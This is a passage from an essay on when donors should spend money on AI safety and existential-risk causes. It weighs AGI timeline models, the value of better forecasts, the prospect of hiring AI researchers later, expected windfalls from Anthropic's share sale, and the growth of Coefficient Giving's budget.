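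The models also treat rapid spending differently. Dickens assumed that a funder could turn any amount of money into research instantly, so waiting until the need was clear didn't make the spending less efficient. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who waits has to fit the work into fewer years and gets much less for the money.

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), Dickens no longer counts leftover money as valuable. He asks how fast to empty his own donor-advised fund if money stops mattering once AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give equal amounts each year until then, as a compromise between early gifts, which can have effects that compound, and later ones, which benefit from better information. He would give 20% of the fund a year if the date were five years away, and 10% if it were ten. If the two dates were equally likely, he would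 put half the fund on each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five.

He then applies the same rule to a range of possible dates with a median of seven years. The first year's gift is around 20% of the starting fund, and later gifts shrink. The first gift is larger than it would be if the fund were split into seven equal gifts of about 14%, because the possibility of a very early date raises it more than the possibility of a late one lowers it.

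This rule assumes that early and late dollars are about equally effective, whereas the other models try to work out how they compare. It also ignores investment returns. Dickens expects 5% a year after inflation, which he says would hardly change the answer. A commenter thought that some funds specialising in AI could return 50% to 100% a year. He or she also argued that if AI and its suppliers grow from 3% of the world's capital to most of it, simply owning them would return about thirtyfold over a decade, or roughly 40% a year. Dickens replied that a few excellent years are no reason to expect more, since shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

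He is right that past returns alone prove little. The commenter's other argument doesn't rely on past returns, but it holds only if current investors have underestimated AI and today's AI companies keep their lead.

### What a better forecast is worth

Since the best spending rate depends so much on the arrival date, a funder might pay for better forecasts before spending on anything else. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimates how much better forecasts would help. He compares two views, one with a median arrival date of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039, taken from Metaculus. A funder who is nearly certain of one view becomes nearly certain of the other and changes the spending schedule to match. The gain is how much better the new schedule does than the old one, judged by the new view.

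Moving from the later date to the earlier one raises the discounted chance of success by about 40% in relative terms (35% in his worked example), while the reverse move raises it by 20%. These gains are about as large as those from replacing a 4% schedule with the best one.

Few people change their minds that completely. Changing the probability of either view by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing, and even going from 40% to 60% gains very little. Under this model, it can therefore be worth paying for research that might overturn a confident view, but not for endlessly refining a forecast already close to even.

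Cook's essay is unclear about who has the most to gain from checking their forecast of when AGI will arrive. By his figures of 40% and 20%, a funder who wrongly expects AGI late makes the worse mistake. Yet he also says that people convinced of an early date have the most to gain, especially when safety is hard, because they may spend money they will need later. He is less confident in these estimates than in the original spending rates. He also notes that actual spending was too low even for the later date, so most funders could safely spend more before settling the question.

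### The inputs in 2026

All of these models except Dickens's latest date from 2020 to 2022, when forecasters expected AGI much later than they do now. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer cited a Metaculus median of 2040, which was eighteen years away, and the surveys behind Dickens's first model pointed to around 2050. Metaculus forecasters now expect AGI in about five years on average. Dickens used seven years in May 2026, and Ord's median of 2038 is about twelve years away.

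The number of years until AGI matters more than the calendar date, so it makes sense to convert the old columns. A median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, which corresponds to 2034 today. The left-hand column, with rates of 25% to 35%, therefore applies to a donor who shares Dickens's seven-year median. Ord's date falls between the left-hand and middle columns, where the medium-difficulty rate is somewhere between 12% and 30%. Someone who in 2022 expected AGI around 2040, and now expects it in the early 2030s, should have more than doubled their spending rate if the other inputs had stayed the same.

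Cook estimates that influence bought in October 2022 has lost nearly two thirds of its value. If money has become more plentiful, the best spending rate goes up. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders alone have promised shares worth $112 billion to charity, though not all of it will go to AI safety. When a fund is that large, the share that a funder should spend may be very different from the amount that the field can absorb.

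The arrival date in these models also has to be the last date when money can affect the outcome. That date may be well before AGI, if companies and governments make the important decisions earlier. It could also be after AGI, if donors can hire AI systems to do safety research during the transition.

### Does money do the most good if AGI comes soon?

Cotton-Barratt's argument favours work on early risks, because people will have more time to prepare for late ones. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) accepts that scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early are more neglected and probably more dangerous, but doubts that this settles whether donors should focus on them. The note compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario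 is.

For work against an AI takeover, that good is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

The second factor also varies with the date. Very fast progress makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power and gives institutions less time to react. A late date gives authoritarian countries more time to catch up. Forethought researchers MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimated the chances that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values end up in charge, and that those people avoid serious mistakes when they reflect on or combine their values. Multiplying these chances gives the value of the future as a share of the value of the best possible future.

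| World | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order for her.) A future without a takeover is therefore worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. If a funder could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035, the same money would have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good.

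MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policy specialists who can start work immediately may well clear that bar. They are less convinced that funders can. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the shortage will probably be of skilled people rather than money, and it is hard to see how anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then. With eight more years, funders could start organisations, train people and raise spending gradually. Resources would also grow by a factor of two to six over those years if effective altruism kept growing at its past rate, which Forethought puts at 10% to 25% a year.

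When the note was written, the 2027 deadline was nearly two years away. Only about thirteen months remain, so it is now harder to spend a large sum in time. But other people will also have more resources by 2035, and governments may be taking the risk more seriously by then. This leaves less for any one donor to fix, so the funder's advantage in 2035 is smaller than the growth figures suggest.

MacAskill and Taylor say plainly that the values in the table are guesses, and they admit that on another day they might have rated the 2027 world highest. The table is more useful as a reminder that lowering takeover risk is worth more in worlds where everything else is likely to go well.

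The comparison also has to account for how likely each world is. If a donor gives the 2027 world a 10% chance and the 2035 world a 40% chance, money aimed at 2027 is the better choice only if it lowers takeover risk between five and six times as much as money aimed at 2035.

People who expect AGI soon can reasonably reply that work aimed at an early date is rarely wasted if AGI comes later. Researchers hired in a hurry in 2027 would know more in 2035, and methods for monitoring today's systems may lead to methods for later ones. But work designed to produce results in 2035 is useless if AGI arrives in 2028. Forethought agrees that urgent work helps build a research community. If this effect is large, a funder could plan for the early date and still get much of the benefit if AGI comes later.

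A donor who agrees with the note about leverage and prefers the 2035 world could still spend quickly, though on slower projects. Forethought's examples of work that suits a later date include reaching students, supporting politicians at the start of their careers, and helping AI safety research become established in China. All of these have to start early because they take years to produce results.

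For donors who mainly want to improve the future if there is no takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour the 2045 world. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so improvements to what comes afterwards are more likely to matter. However, today's AI safety community has unusually close ties with the leading companies, and may lose much of its influence over them by 2045.

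### Saving to hire AI researchers

The strongest reason to save despite short timelines is that funders may later be able to hire AI workers, a point MacAskill and Davidson raise in Forethought's podcast. A foundation that wants a hundred more safety researchers today has to find, train and manage them, and the later recruits will probably be less able than the first. Once an AI system can do the job, the foundation can run a hundred equally skilled copies without recruiting anyone.

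In Cook and Corlouer's terms, this raises the exponent on research spending. At the present value of 0.3, spending ten years' money in a single year produces a fifth as much research as spreading it evenly over the ten years. At 0.7 it produces half as much. At 1 nothing is lost by waiting and spending the money all at once, so the best time to spend depends only on the growth of the fund and the danger of being too late.

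Cook assumed nearly the opposite about the final months. With his exponent of 0.05, doubling last-minute research spending adds only about 3.5% to the research done. He expected the most useful work to happen amid panic, in a few secure laboratories closed to outsiders, with researchers who no longer cared much about pay. He thought these problems outweighed the reasons for optimism, such as finally knowing what AGI looks like. But Cook and Corlouer suggested that anyone who expects a gradual transition with very capable AI assistants should set the returns to last-minute spending high.

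So the case for saving depends on whether donors will be able to use such systems on important safety problems before it is too late, and on how much of their money they can spend in that time. Cook guessed that a funder could spend about a tenth of its money during a six-month warning, with a range of 1% to 50%. If the unspent money is worthless and a dollar does as much good then as now, a fund that can spend a tenth of its money has to grow tenfold for saving to break even. If it can spend half, it has to double. If AI labour instead makes each dollar do five times as much good, a fund that can spend a tenth also has to double.

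MacAskill and Davidson's hoped-for returns of 10 to 100 times would meet the first of these conditions. But according to Forethought's own note, shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI progresses quickly, because over a longer period valuations are more likely to crash or newcomers to take the lead. Fast progress also leaves donors the least time to spend their gains, so those who rely on these shares will tend to have the most money when it is hardest to use.

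If a thousand AI researchers can be hired for the price of a few people, computing power for experiments, access to the most advanced systems and people able to check the results may become scarce. Money saved to hire researchers might then go on these, at much higher prices. AI companies will also hire the same labour for their own safety research, so a donor adds something only by funding work the companies would otherwise neglect.

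Manifund objects that a donor who waits until AI is good enough to replace human researchers, and then gives it huge sums to work on alignment, has come close to letting AI take over. The donor would be relying on systems whose trustworthiness is still in question. People could check some of the work, and might use weaker systems they trust to watch stronger ones, but they would need good methods for this beforehand. This seems the best reply to MacAskill, because cheap AI labour later can't replace the research needed to work out which AI workers donors can rely on.

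Manifund also argues that building an organisation takes time, because staff have to work out what to do, learn to trust one another and earn credibility with outsiders. MacAskill accepts part of this, and says the best grants today are often those that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do that, since they create organisations and show funders what works. If so, the disagreement is more about how much preparation costs than about whether to prepare.

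Some work will stay slow however many AI systems a donor can hire to do research. In a comment on Manifund's essay, Denkenberger gives the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. An AI system could design the crop trial in minutes, but the plants would still need a season to grow. Denkenberger thinks both should be done well before AGI, because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher as AGI approaches.

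## How does money expected from other donors change the comparison?

Organisations take time to grow, so if other donors are about to give much more, a dollar given before theirs may do far more good than one given at the same time. Jeff Kaufman, who directs pathogen detection at the non-profit SecureBio, argued this in December 2025. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, describes the discussion he started among effective altruists.

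Kaufman thought Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, might soon sell shares to the public. Many of its early employees shared his outlook on charity and would suddenly have a lot of money. He was deciding whether to give away some of his savings before that happened.

### One million this year, ten million next year

In Kaufman's example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to add. The last column of the table assumes logarithmic returns to each year's funding.

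| | Charity's funding this year | Charity's funding next year | Gain from the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all now | $1.2 million | $10 million | ln(1.2) = 0.182 |
| Give half each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million | ln(1.1) + ln(1.01) = 0.105 |
| Give it all next year | $1 million | $10.2 million | ln(1.02) = 0.020 |

Kaufman compared the first two options without logarithms. The $100,000 he could give in either year would add 9% to the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year. On the logarithmic assumption, giving everything now does 1.7 times as much good as splitting the money, and nine times as much as waiting. Earning 5% interest hardly matters, because the donor who waits then has $210,000 and the gain rises only from 0.020 to 0.021. A donor would have to give about $8.5 million this year before saving a dollar did as much good as giving another one now.

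These gains depend on treating each year separately, so that a 10% increase in funding does the same good in a year with little funding as in a year with a lot. The curve in the food and industry studies instead counts everything spent so far. On that curve, total progress ends up the same however the donor divides the $200,000, and giving early only brings some of it forward by a year. Treating each year separately fits better when a charity wastes money by spending it quickly. Kaufman had some experience of this, since his own programme had taken time to grow.

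### Growth in funding against growth in savings

The example is a special case of the basic test, in which other people's giving determines how fast the value of the marginal dollar falls. Suppose their funding grows by a rate g each year and savings earn r. After a year, a saved dollar has become 1 + r dollars, but each of them does only 1/(1 + g) times as much good. The saved dollar therefore keeps

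(1 + r) / (1 + g)

of its marginal value. Kaufman's charity has a g of 900%, so at 5% interest a saved dollar keeps about a tenth of its value.

In ordinary times the ratio is close to one. American charitable giving grew by about 4% a year after inflation between 1975 and 2017, so a dollar saved at 5% would have gained slightly. In Trammell's example of two foundations, g was zero, so the patient donor did better by waiting. Trammell advises donors to let others spend first, while Kaufman wanted to spend before them. They expected different things of the other donors, so the same ratio supports both positions.

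Good opportunities may also multiply. If the number of worthwhile projects grows by a rate q, the ratio becomes

(1 + r)(1 + q) / (1 + g)

If funding grows tenfold while projects triple, a saved dollar keeps about 32% of its value. It keeps its full value only if projects grow about 9.5-fold.

This result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. On the research curve in Cook and Corlouer's model, tenfold growth in funding cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of five, instead of ten under logarithmic returns, and a dollar saved for a year keeps 21% of its value, which is still a large loss.

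### Coefficient Giving's rising budget

The clearest figures on growth in funding come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose largest funder is Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

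If these commitments track funding for AI safety as a whole and opportunities have not grown, a dollar saved at 5% from 2025 to 2026 has kept about 37% of its marginal value. A dollar saved since 2024 has kept 19%. A donor's savings would have had to earn 185% over the last year to break even.

The true loss is probably smaller. Many of the new grants cover several years, so spending grows more slowly than commitments. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is getting $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Its previous grants were less than $8.5 million a year, though, so its yearly income from this one funder has more than doubled. Opportunities have also grown. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that better AI systems made safety experiments more practical, so by early 2025 the field lacked money and people more than ideas to test.

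Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for hurrying. One is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The other, which is close to Kaufman's argument, is that it expects a wave of new donors, and that organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". It therefore considers money received today worth more than money received in two years.

The training programme MATS shows how long an organisation can take to grow. In 2019 it was a student side project with a $250,000 grant, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time and employs a few dozen. A donor who first offered money in 2026 could not have funded those seven years of growth. But Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker, chose MATS from among its successes, and its letter doesn't count the early grants that came to nothing.

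### How much Anthropic's donors have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman used, and the sale came earlier than forecasters had expected when he wrote. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, and the table restates all three at the offer price.

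| | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Partly from May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |

The dates reflect lockups, which bar insiders from selling for a set period after a company goes public. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though substantial parts of both could end sooner, after the company reports its results. The new shareholders have therefore contributed little so far to the growth in AI safety funding. Most of the measurable growth came from an existing funder.

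The founders' money is the least certain. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not yet settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Their value has tripled since then without anyone promising a larger share, and it would shrink if the share price fell.

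About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. The estimate of what employees have pledged comes from the news site TechCrunch. Much of this may pass through donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout, so employees can give the money away years before any charity receives it.

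The Public Benefit Fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic, holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund may donate to charities or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic's main example is support for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the main business. These plans don't rule out grants to reduce existential risk, but donors have little reason to expect many.

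### The largest charity in America

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has even more on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its year-end assets.

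Almost none of the $41 million was for existential risk. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States, to spend as they chose.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million of it. The approved grants equal 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. At the customary 5% a year, it would give away more than $8 billion annually.

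Some of the new money bears on existential risk. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" by the middle of 2026. The programme covers engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion "in the years ahead" on this programme and on curing diseases, but it has not published a date or said how it will divide the money.

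### From pledges to a growth rate

The effect on timing depends on how much of this money reaches existential-risk work each year. Assuming current funding of $1 billion a year, the Anthropic founders alone would add $2.24 billion a year, more than tripling the total, if they gave away 10% of the $112 billion each year and a fifth of that went to existential risk. If they gave away 2% a year and a twentieth of that went to existential risk, they would add $112 million a year, or 11%.

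These shares are invented, but neither seems unreasonable. If the new money starts arriving in 2028 and other funding stays level, a dollar saved at 5% from 2026 until then keeps 34% of its marginal value in the first case and 99% in the second. A pledge of $112 billion could therefore create a strong reason to give now or almost none, depending on the share.

Historians of philanthropy would lean towards the slower case. Benjamin Soskis of the Urban Institute told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give most of their money away, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Stripe's Nan Ransohoff has estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Donors may give less than they intend, and the estimate covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare.

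### Have large funders already allowed for this?

If a large funder expects other donors to give much more later, it can spend more of its own money beforehand. Suppose Kaufman's charity also has a funder with $9 million to divide between the two years. The funder should spend all of it this year, which gives the charity $10 million in each year. A small donor then gains nothing by giving this year instead of next.

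Coefficient Giving tries to make an extra dollar equally valuable in each of its causes, and the same reasoning applies across years. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly "because we want to spend faster in response to these trends". Each dollar it spends sooner reduces the advantage of giving before other donors' money arrives, so someone deciding in December 2026 has less to gain from giving early than Kaufman had a year before.

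But Coefficient Giving's budget for AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years, which suggests that it didn't foresee recent developments. Berger writes that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. If he had known in 2024 how things would look in 2026, Coefficient Giving would presumably have spent more then.

The budget figures alone can't settle this, because a perfectly informed funder would also choose a sixfold rise if good opportunities had grown sixfold. Growth in opportunities surely explains some of the rise, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it, given how much Coefficient Giving attributes to changed forecasts and to its own faster procedures.

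There is also a limit to how much one funder can even out spending over time. Transformer put the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with his wife Cari Tuna, at about $10 billion, a little over a quarter of the value of the founders' pledge in March. That much money could fill a gap of $2 billion a year for a few years, if someone had time to find the grants.

### What if the money never comes?

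Effective altruists have planned around a technology fortune before. When Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, charities that had relied on promised grants from his Future Fund never received them, and the bankruptcy led to clawbacks of grants the fund had already paid.

Kaufman replies that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw back their donations even if the whole AI industry crashed. This is a good answer for money that charities have already received, but not for money that donors have only promised. Donors can withhold that money for any reason, and the amount depends on the price of one company's shares. Those shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%.

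A lower share price wouldn't change much by itself. If the founders' shares lost half their value, the pledge would still be worth $56 billion, and the field's funding would still more than double in the faster of the two hypothetical cases. The larger danger is that the money never arrives.

Suppose there is an even chance that Kaufman's charity gets $10 million next year and an even chance that it gets $1 million again. A saved dollar then keeps

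1.05 × (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.58

of its value on average. Giving now is still better, but by much less than when the $10 million was certain. Using the average funding of $5.5 million would wrongly give 0.19, because it misses how valuable the dollar would be if the others failed to give.

Now suppose that if the expected wave of donations doesn't come, existing donors also leave and the charity gets only $500,000. A saved dollar is then worth 1.10 times as much as a dollar given now, so waiting is slightly better. A donor who fears another collapse like FTX's therefore has a reason to keep some money in reserve, and to hold it in assets other than AI shares, which would probably crash in the same year.

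The chance that expected gifts won't come also affects what early money should buy. Part of early money's value comes from preparing a charity to use larger gifts later, and that part is lost if they don't come. A charity that doubles its staff in 2026 because it expects rich new donors in 2027 may have to lay off the new staff in 2028 if those donors don't give. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Donors can reduce the risk of layoffs by funding new posts for two or three years upfront.

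### Too few people to give the money away

The field may be limited by funders' capacity to make grants rather than by money. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told Pollard, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. Its 2025 grants for technical AI safety averaged less than $800,000. At that size, giving away Ransohoff's $37 billion would take more than 47,000 grants a year.

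In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise much in 2026. Its grantmakers could either expand existing groups or help start new ones, which takes far more work per dollar at first. By the end of August, it had committed more in one month than in all of 2025.

It got past the limit partly by making larger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also simplified its procedures, so a typical grant now needs only one approval besides the investigator's. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

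So grantmaking capacity can expand a lot in a few months. It will take years to find out whether the quality of the grants has held up. Larger and quicker grants are also likely to favour people whom the grantmakers already know.

A shortage of grantmakers lowers the value of extra money this year, but it is a weak reason to save the money for next year, because the shortage will be worse by then if funds grow faster than grantmaking staff. It is better to pay for capacity. Kaufman thought the most valuable early gifts were those that prepare organisations to use later ones. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is an example from outside existential risk. Its recipients need mobile phones, so this year it raised money for a supply chain that could deliver many more phones if donations surge.

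Small donors have an advantage here. Someone who already knows a project well can fund it without taking up a professional grantmaker's time, and $50,000 may be enough to get a new group to the point where a large funder will consider it.

### Causes the new donors may pass over

Each cause has its own g. Donors with AI fortunes are likely to favour AI safety research, evaluation of AI models and perhaps biosecurity. Transformer predicts that little of the Anthropic money will reach critics such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If that is right, Anthropic's share sale gives supporters of those groups no reason to donate sooner.

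Some groups will turn down some of the expected money. The AI evaluator METR, for example, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Many of the new donors therefore can't fund METR, however rich they become, but a donor with no ties to the industry can.

Backup plans for food and industry may receive very little of this money. They are not among the four areas Zaremba lists, although he says the programme will expand. Funding for the security of critical systems could reduce the chance of a cyber attack that halts industry, but it wouldn't pay for the radios and printed instructions that people would need afterwards.

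If funding for food stays level, g is zero and a dollar saved at 5% gains value. Kaufman's argument then gives no reason to hurry, and the case for giving now depends on the danger of a nuclear war or harvest failure in the meantime, or on keeping ALLFED's remaining staff together. But the field is so small that a donor can't be sure funding will stay level. One gift of $10 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the founders' pledge, would be six times ALLFED's yearly budget before its cuts. With a 10% chance that such a gift raises the field's funding tenfold next year, a saved dollar keeps about 96% of its value, so the choice is close to even.

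The new money also affects which cause a donor should choose. If yearly funding for AI safety triples while funding for food stays the same, the next dollar for food roughly triples in value relative to the next dollar for AI safety. A donor who misses the chance to fund AI safety before the new money arrives could still give to food afterwards, and would lose much less by waiting.
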